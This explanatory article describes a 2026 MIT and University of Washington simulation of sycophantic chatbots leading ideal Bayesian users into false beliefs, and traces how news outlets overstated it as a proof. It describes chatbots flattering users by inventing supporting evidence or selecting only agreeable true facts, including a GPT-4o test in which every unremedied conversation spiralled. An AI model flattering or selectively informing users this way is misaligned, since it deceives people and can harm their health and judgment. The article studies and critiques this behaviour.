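# Media coverage of the 2026 MIT and University of Washington paper on sycophantic chatbots and delusional spirals

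## What the MIT and University of Washington paper modelled and found

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy means a bias towards agreeing with users and validating what they say. In a February 2026 paper, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Washington used a computer simulation to test whether this bias could lead even a perfectly rational person to a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who talks to a simulated sycophantic chatbot and, in some runs, becomes almost certain of something untrue. The simulation involved no real people or commercial chatbots. News outlets reported the result widely in April 2026 and again from August, and some called it a proof.

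The authors are Kartik Chandra and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley of MIT's computer science laboratory, Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences, and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington in Seattle. They posted the paper as a preprint, before peer review, on 22 February 2026. It appears to have remained a preprint, and no conference or journal publication is known. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a mathematical study of sycophancy from July, still lists it as a preprint. In late August, *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* (2026), an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land, still described the first version.

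### The question and the ideal Bayesian

Chatbots learn to flatter largely through training. Developers collect people's reactions to a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what people liked, which is often agreement. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As a rough estimate of how common sycophancy is, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Fanous and colleagues, who found it in 50% to 70% of cases across a range of leading models.

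During 2025, journalists described users who developed outlandish beliefs over long conversations with chatbots. The press and some researchers call this "AI psychosis", though it is not a clinical diagnosis. The usual explanation was a feedback loop in which the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more convinced and sends a bolder message. The MIT and University of Washington researchers knew of no formal theory of how such a loop would work, and they set out to build one.

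The researchers also wanted to test two remedies, stopping chatbots from stating falsehoods and warning users about flattery. Press accounts gave reason to doubt the second. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he lived in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them but went on spiralling. It was unclear whether they were reasoning badly or whether a flawless reasoner would also have had trouble.

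The flawless reasoner in the paper is an ideal Bayesian, an imagined person who updates her beliefs on new evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. A 50/50 belief has odds of 1 to 1, and a 75/25 belief has odds of 3 to 1. When evidence arrives, she works out how many times likelier it would be if the first answer were true than if the second were, and multiplies her odds by that number. She never forgets, never thinks wishfully and never gives evidence more weight than her understanding of its source allows.

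Economists and cognitive scientists have used ideal Bayesian reasoners for decades to study echo chambers and political polarisation, and have found that both can arise without anyone reasoning carelessly. The paper's researchers treat the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist a flattering chatbot. If even an ideal Bayesian can spiral, it should be no surprise that humans do. This comparison holds only for people who want to use what the chatbot tells them. Someone who ignored it would never spiral, but would also learn nothing from it.

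### One round of conversation

The simulated conversation is about a single yes-or-no question, labelled H. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The true answer is always H = 1. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. The program draws it at random from her current belief, so that a user who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous voices that view in about seven rounds out of ten. She might write that she is having doubts about the flu shot.
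2. The bot privately collects some data points that bear on the question. The authors compare them to the day's headlines. One might concern a study of vaccines and autism, which found either a link or no link. Another might concern a child's reaction to this year's flu shot, either a mildly sore arm or a severe allergic reaction.
3. The bot picks one data point and reports it to the user, truthfully or otherwise.
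4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from the revised belief.

The impartial and sycophantic bots differ in the third step. Suppose the study found no link, the child had a severe allergic reaction, and the user has just said she thinks vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic bot reports whatever would most raise her confidence in her opinion, whether or not it is true. It can report the allergic reaction, which is true, or invent a study that did find a link, which researchers call a hallucination.

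In each round, the simulated bot flatters the user with a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate π, and otherwise answers impartially. The rate ranges from 0 (always impartial) to 1 (always flattering). A flattering reply supports whatever the user has just said, so if she calls vaccines dangerous in one round and safe in the next, it supports each view in turn. The bot does not aim to persuade her that vaccines are dangerous, and any lasting false belief develops through the repeated exchange.

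In the paper's vaccine illustration, the value 1 marks the alarming headline, but in its numerical settings, 1 is the more common value when vaccines are safe. This difference in labelling doesn't affect the results. It is simplest to call a report alarming if it favours the false answer and reassuring if it favours the true one.

### The settings

The user starts out thinking vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The bot collects two data points each round. Each is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous; otherwise it is alarming. Each data point is therefore weak evidence. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, but each data point still has a 40% chance of being alarming.

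Each conversation lasts 100 rounds. The authors varied the sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each rate. They call it a delusional spiral when the user's confidence in the false answer grows over time. They call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when the user reaches at least 99% confidence in that answer at any point in the conversation, even if she later recovers. The 99% threshold represents the point at which somebody might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

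Chandra and colleagues say they chose these values arbitrarily, within what seemed plausible. Rates are lower in every condition if the user starts out trusting vaccines or the threshold is stricter than 99%, but the pattern of differences between conditions stays the same. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, used the simulation framework to test their own remedies. With 50 rounds, a 90% threshold and a sycophancy rate of 0.9, 53.6% of 1,000 conversations crossed the threshold when no remedy was applied. In a further test, they kept the simulated user but replaced the simulated bot with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, set up to be highly sycophantic. Every conversation without a remedy ended in a spiral.

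### Twelve alarming reports

The simplest user in the paper, the naive user, is an ideal Bayesian whose only mistake is to assume that the bot is impartial. An alarming report from an impartial bot would be 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5) as if they are safe (2/5), so each one she receives multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5.

The first alarming report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, the second to 69%, and the fifth to 88%. After ten in a row, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, which is a confidence of 98.3%. The eleventh raises her confidence to 98.9%, and the twelfth raises it past the threshold to 99.2%, or odds of about 130 to 1. A reassuring report divides the odds by 1.5, which cancels one alarming report. She therefore reaches a catastrophic spiral only if, at some point in the 100 rounds, she has heard twelve more alarming reports than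 reassuring ones.

With an impartial bot, that almost never happens. Only 40% of its reports are alarming, so any lead they gain tends to shrink. The chance of reaching a lead of twelve is (2/3)¹², or less than 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. The paper measures everything else against this baseline.

Flattery makes the next report depend on what the user already believes. If p is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, a bot that can hallucinate gives her an alarming report with probability π × p + (1 − π) × 0.4. At π = 0.5, the bottom of the range that Fanous and colleagues measured, and with p starting at 0.5, the chance of an alarming report is 45%. One such report raises p to 0.6 and the chance of another to 50%. A second raises the chance to about 55%, and from then on the conversation leans towards the false answer, even though the bot is impartial half the time. At π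 = 0.1 an alarming report never becomes more likely than not, because the chance never exceeds 46%. That is still higher than an impartial bot's 40%, so long unlucky runs become more common. The authors find a rate of delusional spirals significantly above the baseline even at this level.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) later generalised this behaviour in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. They treat the logarithm of the user's odds as moving continuously through a landscape. Once the feedback between an echoing bot and a user who enjoys flattery passes a critical strength, the landscape has two valleys, one at the true belief and one at the false. A small initial tilt can then determine where the user ends up. They object that the earlier work explains such transitions only by heuristic arguments and case studies. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it does not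 affect the simulated rates.

The rate of catastrophic spirals reaches one half at π = 1, when the bot always flatters. Headlines later focused on this figure, which results from the model's symmetry. The always-flattering bot can invent whatever supports the user's latest opinion, so its reports carry no information about vaccines, and swapping the words "safe" and "dangerous" would change nothing in the process. The user starts at 50/50, and the feedback drives her to one extreme or the other, each about half the time. The users who end up nearly certain of the truth have no better reason for their belief than those who end up nearly certain of the falsehood.

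The authors write that the outcome at π = 1 follows the opinion the user first expressed. This is slightly too strong, because in their model the first opinion makes the matching outcome more likely but does not guarantee it. A user who first voices the false opinion moves to 60% confidence in it, which leaves a 40% chance that she voices the opposite opinion in the next round.

### Four pairings of user and bot

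The researchers ran the same simulation with two kinds of user and two kinds of flattering bot. The users are the naive user and an informed user, who knows that the bot may flatter and estimates how often it does so from its replies. The bots are the one that can hallucinate and a factual sycophant, which reports only true data points but picks the ones that best support the user's opinion. The paper plots the rate of catastrophic spirals for each pairing.

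| User | Flattering bot | Rate of catastrophic spirals, compared with an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Can hallucinate | Significantly higher from π = 0.1 upwards; climbs to 0.5 at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | Significantly higher from π = 0.1 and rising with π, but lower overall than with a hallucinating bot |
| Informed | Can hallucinate | Significantly higher from π = 0.1 to π = 0.5; declines from π = 0.6 |
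| Informed | Factual | Significantly higher from π = 0.2 and rising with π; higher than with a hallucinating bot |

The rates are far lower for informed users than for naive ones. PPC Land noted that the scale for informed users runs to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users.

A bot that invents claims could mislead users without flattering them, so the authors added a control bot that hallucinates with the same probability π but chooses its claim at random, whatever the user has said. This bot also causes spirals, because its random claims obscure some of the true evidence. But only half of its inventions are alarming, even when the user is already convinced of the danger, so the user's beliefs don't influence what it says. With naive users, the flattering bot produced significantly more catastrophic spirals than the control at every sycophancy rate above zero. Because the two bots differ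 only in how they choose their claims, the comparison supports the word "cause" in the paper's title, as a claim about the model.

### How a bot misleads with true facts

Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents before they answer and cite them. The paper models a chatbot of this kind, whose training still rewards pleasing the user, as a "factual sycophant". Over 100 rounds it gives the user 100 true reports, so one might expect it to be harmless.

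A factual sycophant misleads by choosing which true data point to report. When vaccines are safe, each of the two data points is reassuring with probability 3/5, so both are reassuring in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds and at least one is alarming in the other 64%. If the user has just voiced the false opinion, the sycophant reports an alarming data point in all of that 64%, whereas an impartial bot would report one in only 40% of rounds. The naive user assumes the data point was chosen at random, so she gives each report the full factor of 1.5.

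The same selection favours the truth when she voices the true opinion. The bot then has a reassuring fact to offer in 84% of rounds, and she hears an alarming one in the other 16%. On average, a user at 50/50 hears an alarming fact in 40% of rounds, the same as with an impartial bot. The restriction to facts helps so much because the evidence still pulls her towards the truth at the start of the conversation. The pull reverses only when her confidence in the false answer passes about 71%, which takes a lead of three alarming reports. Most conversations never get that far. In those that do, an always-flattering factual bot reinforces the false belief from then on.

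Evidence from outside the simulation suggests that this kind of selection also matters in real systems. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a study from the same month, combines theory with an experiment. It reports that a popular chatbot in its default state affected people much as giving them confirming evidence would, making them more confident but bringing them no closer to the truth.

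### Why a warned user can still spiral

The authors model the informed user with four levels of reasoning. At the lowest level, an impartial bot does not reason about the user. At the second, a naive user assumes that she is talking to such a bot. At the third, a sycophantic bot chooses its replies to please a naive user. At the top, the informed user understands how the sycophantic bot works but does not know its sycophancy rate, so she starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she jointly revises her beliefs about vaccines and about the bot.

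A user who knows the bot's strategy can weigh its reports properly. Suppose she knew the bot was a factual sycophant that always flatters, and had just said that vaccines are dangerous. She would get an alarming report in 84% of rounds if she were right and in 64% if she were wrong, so such a report should multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.31, not 1.5. A reassuring report would be much stronger evidence, because the bot would give one only if it had nothing alarming to offer. It should divide her odds by 2.25.

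She does not know the bot's sycophancy rate, though, and must infer it from how often the bot agrees with her. That evidence is ambiguous, because an honest bot also agrees with her when she happens to be right. On average, across the 10,000 conversations at each setting, her estimate ends up tracking the true rate. With a heavily flattering bot she discounts what she hears and stays near 50/50, and with a mostly honest one she moves towards the truth. In some unlucky runs, however, her belief in early alarming reports and her trust in the bot reinforce each other. This happens even at π = 0.5, where the bot's true rate equals the average of her initial guesses.

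When the bot can hallucinate, an informed user can detect very frequent flattery, which explains the decline in spirals from π = 0.6. She has more trouble recognising the random bot's inventions because they do not follow her opinions. With the naive user, the random bot caused significantly fewer spirals than the flattering one, but with the informed user that difference is no longer significant at π of 0.8 or more. The factual sycophant misleads informed users more often than the hallucinating one does, and the paper conjectures that this is because flattery may be harder to detect statistically in selected facts than in fabrications.

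Chandra and colleagues liken the informed user's position to "Bayesian persuasion", a result that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate by choosing strategically what evidence to produce, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the prosecutor wants a conviction, whereas the simulated bot has no preferred answer and agrees with whatever view the user expresses.

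### Recommendations and the stated limit

The authors make three recommendations to developers and policymakers. The first is to stop treating delusional spirals as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking, since even an ideal reasoner can spiral. The simulation supports this as a possibility, but it cannot show how much careless reasoning contributed to any actual case.

The paper's second recommendation is to reduce sycophancy itself, because reducing hallucinations will not be enough. In the simulations, naive users spiral less often as sycophancy falls, whichever bot they talk to. Informed users talking to a hallucinating bot, however, are at greatest risk when its sycophancy rate, π, is moderate. In this model, lowering π from 0.9 to 0.5 would make catastrophic spirals more common among them, and only a reduction to a low rate would help.

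The third point concerns awareness campaigns, which the researchers expect to lower the rate of spirals but not end them. They add that even a rate slightly above the impartial baseline could matter when a chatbot has a very large number of users.

The researchers note that their paper addresses only how sycophancy affects belief formation, while people with "AI psychosis" often show other symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot or withdrawing from friends. Attachment of that kind may need a separate explanation. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, distinguishes sycophancy from fostering attachment because a model can do either without the other. For example, it can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging an emotional bond. The MIT and University of Washington simulation doesn't include the user's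 friendships or her feelings about the bot. It includes only her belief about one fact and, if someone has warned her, her belief about the bot's honesty.

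## How the paper reached the news between February and April 2026

The MIT and University of Washington preprint went online at 12:13 UTC on 22 February 2026, according to PPC Land. The earliest news reports with a known date appeared on 2 April, more than five weeks later. By then a thread about the paper had spread widely on X, and the journal *Science* had published a Stanford study of flattery by commercial chatbots. Much of the April coverage reflects either the thread or the Stanford study.

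### Five quiet weeks

Delusions among chatbot users were already a news story in March. On 20 March, Dupré (2026) reported on an analysis of conversations between chatbots and delusional users in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, published on the technology site Futurism. The chatbots had frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The Stanford researchers' *Science* study, which tested 11 AI models and recruited more than 2,400 people, followed six days later. Both studies gave reporters real chatbots and real people to write about, whereas the preprint had only a simulated user with a yes-or-no question. No known report on the preprint has a confirmed date in February or March.

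One article, IBTimes UK's *Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?*, may date from those weeks. Its text has no publication date, and its copyright line reads 2025, which is earlier than the paper. It describes "a recent research paper" and mentions neither the *Science* study nor the anecdotes that later circulated on X. That would fit an article from March, but a reporter writing in April could also have left out the study and the anecdotes.

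### The thread on X and Ethan Mollick's objection

Around 31 March, an X user named Nav Toor posted a widely shared thread about the paper. The main account of the thread is Blockchain.News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* (2026), an entry on a technology news site time-stamped 5:46 a.m. on 1 April. The entry summarises a post in which Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI, responded to the thread, so both posts must predate the time stamp.

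The entry is a weak source. It appears to be software-generated, because much of the text is generic market forecasts and another entry in the same format ends with a leftover word count. Its most important sentence is also confused: it attributes the objections to unnamed critics, "as noted by" Toor's post, but Toor seems to have made the claim the critics rejected. Mollick most likely quoted Toor's post to object to it.

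According to Blockchain.News, the thread claimed that an MIT paper proved mathematically that ChatGPT induces delusional spiralling. It also claimed that the researchers had tested two industry fixes, truthfulness constraints and warnings about flattery, and that both fail because of how developers train chatbots on human feedback. The thread included two anecdotes, one about a user whose 300-hour conversation with a chatbot led to grandiose beliefs, and one about a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who had hospitalised 12 patients for psychosis linked to chatbots.

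These anecdotes seem to come from outside the paper. Its introduction mentions Allan Brooks's supposed mathematical discovery, but not the 300 hours of conversation or the 12 patients, and its abstract names no commercial chatbot. Because the thread mixed the simulation with stories about real people and a real product, a reader could easily have taken all of it for the paper's findings.

According to the same summary, Mollick objected that the work is a stylised model and proves nothing about what ChatGPT's designers intended. The paper supports both points. Chandra and colleagues call their model "simple" in the abstract and limit the main result to what happens "in this model", and the simulation does not test any company's intentions. Mollick apparently also complained that complex mental health issues were being mixed up with weak evidence. That criticism fits the thread better than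 the paper, which limits its result to how beliefs form. Blockchain.News adds that the thread cited no peer-reviewed clinical study.

Mollick had made a similar complaint three weeks earlier. According to Blockchain.News' *Latest Analysis* (2026), he objected on 8 March to a post with 15,000 likes about a study of ChatGPT and creativity. The post claimed that users' creativity fell over time, but the researchers had followed 61 participants and found no fall after 30 days, with the ChatGPT group still well ahead. Mollick advised people to paste such a claim into a leading AI model with a link to the source and ask whether the evidence supported it.

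### The first week of April

At least four outlets covered the paper on Thursday 2 April. Inshorts, an Indian app that condenses the news into very short items, ran one headlined *MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users in a 'delusional spiral'*. It mentioned a man who spent 300 hours believing that he had invented a groundbreaking maths formula.

Dominguez (2026) opened with the same man in *MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional*, a newsletter sent to subscribers of The AI Corner that day. Dominguez put "designed" in the headline a day after Mollick had apparently objected to that reading. After describing the danger, Dominguez offered paying subscribers a "complete playbook" that included nine prompts for getting honest answers from chatbots.

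Neither Inshorts nor Dominguez credits Toor for the 300-hour story, and both could have found it elsewhere, since *The New York Times* had reported it in 2025. The evidence that the thread influenced them is the timing and a few shared details. That inference is reasonable for these two items but weaker for the others that appeared on 2 April, which do not tell the story.

In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Flattery Can Lead Even Rational Individuals Into Delusions* gave the paper's full title and described the simulation at some length. At 21:07 UTC that evening, Shahid (2026) covered the paper for the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto in *New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional*. The article is short and has no figures, but Shahid states outright that the researchers did not test real users.

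On 4 April, the Indian newspaper Gujarat Samachar published or updated *Overreliance on AI chatbots may weaken critical thinking, warn MIT researchers* (2026). The article paired the preprint with another paper it also attributed to MIT, "Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse", which is about people putting less effort into learning as AI answers improve. The article presented both as warnings about relying on AI too much, which is not the preprint's subject.

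Another Indian outlet, Asianet Newsable, covered the preprint together with the Stanford study that *Science* published on 26 March. Its article must have appeared between that date and 7 April, when Inshorts published a condensed version, *Study finds ChatGPT and AI chatbots are changing the way we think* (2026). The trade site Telecom Live reposted the opening of a similar article as *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI chatbots may be damaging how you think*. The Daily Mail and the Indian news service NewsBytes also covered the paper that spring.

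The AI news site The Decoder published the most detailed of the spring articles, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. The article mentions the *Science* study as already published, so it appeared after 26 March.

Blaze Media's *A new study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people crazy* (2026) has the least certain date of these reports. It is an essay by the novelist Andrew Edwards in the technology section of TheBlaze, an American conservative outlet. It has a 2026 copyright line, calls the paper "recently released" and dates the *New York Times* story to "last year". These details fit any month from late February onwards, so the essay is probably, but not certainly, one of the spring reports.

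| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Type of outlet | Headline | How the text identifies the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Inshorts | News digest app, India | "MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users in a 'delusional spiral'" | MIT only |
| 2 April | The AI Corner, by Dominguez | Subscription newsletter | "MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional" | Title, authors, date and preprint number |
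| 2 April | The Asia Business Daily | Business newspaper, South Korea | "AI Flattery Can Lead Even Rational Individuals Into Delusions" | Title and MIT laboratory |
| 2 April | BeInCrypto, by Shahid | Cryptocurrency news site | "New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional" | MIT laboratory |
| 4 April (updated) | Gujarat Samachar | Newspaper, India | "Overreliance on AI chatbots may weaken critical thinking, warn MIT researchers" | Title and MIT |
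| 26 March to 7 April | Asianet Newsable | News site, India | Headline unknown; opens with new studies of a "delusion spiral" | MIT and the preprint server |
| 7 April | Inshorts | News digest app, India | "Study finds ChatGPT and AI chatbots are changing the way we think" | "A joint MIT and Stanford study" |
| After 26 March | The Decoder | AI news site | "Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove" | All the authors' institutions; "Chandra et al." in an image credit |
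| Unknown | IBTimes UK | General news site | "Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?" | "A recent research paper" |
| Unknown | TheBlaze, owned by Blaze Media | Conservative news and opinion site, US | "A new study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people crazy" | Title and one MIT department |
| Unknown | TelecomLive | Telecoms trade site, India | "ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI chatbots may be damaging how you think" | One of "two major studies from MIT and Stanford" |

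Most of this coverage left out the University of Washington. The Decoder named it, and Dominguez first credited the paper to "MIT and Berkeley", then gave the correct institutions further down. Other outlets called the paper an MIT study, except IBTimes UK, which named neither university.

### How the reports drew on one another

The clearest case of copying is a post on Binance Square, the social feed of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It repeats the body of Shahid's article word for word without mentioning Shahid or BeInCrypto. A space is missing between two sentences where BeInCrypto's version has a paragraph break, as often happens when someone pastes text from one page to another. BeInCrypto may have syndicated the article itself, so the duplication isn't necessarily plagiarism.

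The Inshorts item of 7 April ends with a link to its source, Asianet Newsable, but introduced an error in condensing Asianet's article. Asianet described work by separate teams at MIT and Stanford, published on a preprint server and in *Science*. Inshorts reported this as one joint study.

A small difference in wording helps to trace other connections. The paper's term is "delusional spiral", which Inshorts and Shahid both used on 2 April. Asianet attributed the phrase "delusion spiral" to the researchers, and the same phrase appears in the Telecom Live text and the second Inshorts item. All three also pair MIT with Stanford and name the same three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

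Inshorts took the phrase from Asianet, but the article on Telecom Live is a different one. It opens with a question about whether readers knew that their favourite chatbots might be harming them, and it mentions recent controversies over ChatGPT that Asianet leaves out. Telecom Live names no original publisher and offers only a "Read more" link. The shared wording suggests that one article drew on the other or that both drew on an earlier report, but it is unclear which.

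This group of articles had formed by 5 April, the date of the entry *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor uses AI to collect and classify news reports of harm from AI systems. The entry mentions the "delusion spiral", the two universities and the three chatbots. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the matter as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", on the grounds that the use of these chatbots had "directly led to" psychological harm. It lists death among the types of harm.

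That classification is wrong for the preprint, because a simulated user cannot be harmed. The Stanford researchers measured effects on real people, such as less willingness to apologise after a quarrel, but these are far less serious than death. Chandra and colleagues mention at least 14 deaths in their introduction, citing earlier journalism on serious cases of delusional spiralling. Within five days of the thread, the OECD's monitor, a public register of AI harms, had listed the simulation as part of an event in which people were hurt, though the OECD attaches a notice that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

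Gujarat Samachar's article is also second-hand, which its writers acknowledged by introducing the findings with "as per reports" and the warning with "reportedly". Some of their accurate details do not appear in the paper's abstract, such as the user's neutral starting view and the thousands of simulated conversations. Whoever wrote the reports they relied on had probably looked beyond the abstract. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an undated article on a United Nations University site, gives the paper's posting date and lead author correctly but relies on a secondary "Doolly analysis" for part of its account.

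### Who read the paper and who spoke to an expert

The Decoder clearly worked from the full paper. Its article reproduces the four charts of spiral rates, gives the number of conversations and rounds, and retells the case of Eugene Torres from the introduction. It ends by warning that the model is far from real conditions. The Asia Business Daily also went beyond the abstract. It reports a result found only in the body of the paper, that users who know about flattery are more vulnerable to a bot that sticks to facts.

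By contrast, Edwards's essay for TheBlaze relies on the abstract and quotes it at length. Edwards describes the study's two approaches as testing an ideally rational user and warning the user about flattery. In the abstract, the ideal user is the basis of the whole model, and the two remedies are warning users and preventing the chatbot from making false claims. IBTimes UK and Shahid describe the remedies correctly, but their accounts of the research contain little that isn't in the abstract. Shahid adds a loose example of someone asking about a health concern, and IBTimes UK adds general background on echo chambers and on users who became attached to chatbots.

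None of these articles includes an interview with any of the paper's four authors. The Asia Business Daily comes closest, quoting "the researchers" as saying that fact-based flattery is better at "breaching the user's logical defenses and implanting delusions". This does not sound like the paper, which offers only a cautious conjecture on the point. The article is probably a translation from Korean, and a paraphrase may have become a direct quotation in the process.

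The coverage quotes few outside experts. IBTimes UK refers to "experts" and "some psychiatrists" without naming any. Asianet names Elon Musk as one of several technology leaders who had called the matter a "major problem", but does not say when or where. Edwards quotes the neuroscientist Michael Halassa on people who spend hours, often late at night, talking to a system that never disagrees with them, but Halassa wrote that in his own newsletter in 2025, before the paper existed. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but takes the remark from the paper.

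Mollick was the only named academic known to have commented on the claims about the paper in the week it became news. He objected publicly before any of the 2 April reports appeared, but Shahid, The Asia Business Daily, Asianet Newsable and The Decoder do not mention his objection.

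## How a simulation came to be reported as a proof

Mollick's objection was partly about how strongly the result could be stated. Chandra and colleagues write in their abstract that they "show" that a perfectly rational user is vulnerable "in this model". After comparing their bots, they "take these results to suggest" that sycophancy is a cause. Many reports used stronger words. Inshorts reported that MIT researchers "prove" that chatbots like ChatGPT can send users into a spiral. It also named Gemini and Grok, although the researchers ran none of the three. The Decoder wrote in its headline that researchers "formally prove" the effect, and the United Nations University article described "a formal mathematical proof from MIT". Dominguez made the strongest claims, writing in a headline that MIT had proved ChatGPT "is designed to" make people delusional and in a subheading that this happens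 to rational people "every single time".

The word "formal" may be part of why the simulation was reported as a proof. The researchers call their work a "formal computational model", meaning they wrote their assumptions as mathematics that a computer could run. The Decoder's article uses the word in this sense when it describes the team as the first to "formally investigate" the role of flattery, and only the headline pairs it with "prove".

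Some writers made the strong claim and corrected it in the same piece. The newsletter Ninzaverse said the study "mathematically proves" that chatbots can encourage logical people to become delusional, then added that the study doesn't experiment with ChatGPT users. The Decoder ended by warning that real users probably behave very differently and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen with today's chatbots. Shahid never used the word "prove" and wrote that the study "did not test real users."

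### Theorems, estimates and counterexamples

A theorem follows from its assumptions by logic, with no margin of error. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University prove one in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, the chatbot produces examples as if the hypothesis were true, and she mistakes them for independent evidence. Her belief after the exchange equals her belief before it when averaged over every hypothesis she might voice and every example she might receive. The examples arrive in the proportions she already expected, so she learns nothing from them on average. Individual users can still grow more certain, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

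Chandra and colleagues present simulation estimates instead of a proof. Each estimate comes from counting how many of 10,000 simulated conversations end in a delusional spiral. When about half do, the margin of error is roughly one percentage point either way. The estimates apply only to the settings they simulated.

A simulation can nevertheless settle whether something is possible, and this is the best defence of the word "prove". A single working model in which flattery poses extra risk to a perfectly rational user refutes the claim that it never does. The comparison with an impartial bot is needed to show that the risk is extra, because bad luck alone can occasionally make a rational user 99% sure of something false.

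For the naive user, who assumes the bot is impartial, the result can be worked out on a pocket calculator, without a simulation. If the bot always flatters and can invent evidence, she has a 50% chance of voicing the false opinion in the first round and hearing an alarming report in reply. That report raises her confidence in the opinion to 60%, which is also the chance that the next report is alarming, and so on. Multiplying the first twelve chances gives a 9.4% probability that she hears twelve alarming reports in a row, which takes her past the 99% threshold. With an impartial bot, her chance of ever reaching that threshold is below 0.8%. This proves that flattery can make a naive Bayesian more likely to spiral in the model.

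The claim "Researchers prove that a perfectly rational user can spiral" is therefore defensible, as long as the reader knows the user is imaginary. The Decoder's headline comes close, since it says chatbots "can" break "ideal rational thinkers". The Inshorts headline also uses "can", but it replaces the simulated bot with ChatGPT and the ideal reasoner with ordinary users.

### Settings, products and intentions

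Dominguez wrote that the rational user ended up delusional "every time the model ran". The paper contradicts this even for the naive user. It plots ten randomly selected conversations with a bot that flatters 80% of the time, and in some of them the user quickly becomes confident of the truth. In a separate, later experiment by Beaumaster and Schrater with GPT-4o, every conversation without a remedy did end in a spiral.

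The United Nations University article makes a similar mistake when it calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism". Chandra and colleagues report that spirals are less common when the user starts out more confident of the truth, and a calculation from the model's rules shows how much less common. If the bot always flatters and can invent evidence, a naive user who starts out 50% confident of the truth has about a one-in-two chance of a catastrophic spiral. That chance falls to about 26% for a user who starts at 60%, about 10% at 69%, and less than 0.1% at 88%, however long the conversation lasts.

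Later models also allow users to resist the bot's influence. Ghosh and colleagues multiply the strength of the bot's echo by the user's love of flattery. If the product stays below a threshold, which depends on how strongly her own reasoning pulls her back, she remains rational even with a flattering bot. They give an informed user almost no love of flattery, which by assumption removes her feedback loop with a hallucinating bot. In the MIT and University of Washington model, by contrast, an informed user can still spiral. So whether a warning protects her completely depends partly on how the modeller represents it.

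Other omissions could make the original simulation too mild or too severe. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes an extension by a researcher named Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. The same paper adds a network of other people. In its simulations, a few well-connected people who learn the truth can lead the rest to abandon a false belief, but without them the false belief persists.

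The model also represents commercial chatbots only loosely. The paper took its estimate of real sycophancy from measurements by Fanous and colleagues, which Batista and Griffiths describe in more detail. The tested models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. A chatbot that is sycophantic 58% of the time may therefore mislead people much less than the simulated hallucinating bot does at the same rate.

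The closest the paper comes to saying "designed to" is a quotation from US Senator Amy Klobuchar, who told a hearing in October 2025 that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear". Chandra and colleagues quote her remark as one example of the theory that flattery feeds delusions. Designing a product to please people is different from designing it to delude them. Dominguez, like the researchers, traces the flattery to training on users' ratings, which makes it a side effect, contrary to the headline. Ninzaverse rejected the claim: "No one designed ChatGPT with the intention of making users delusional."

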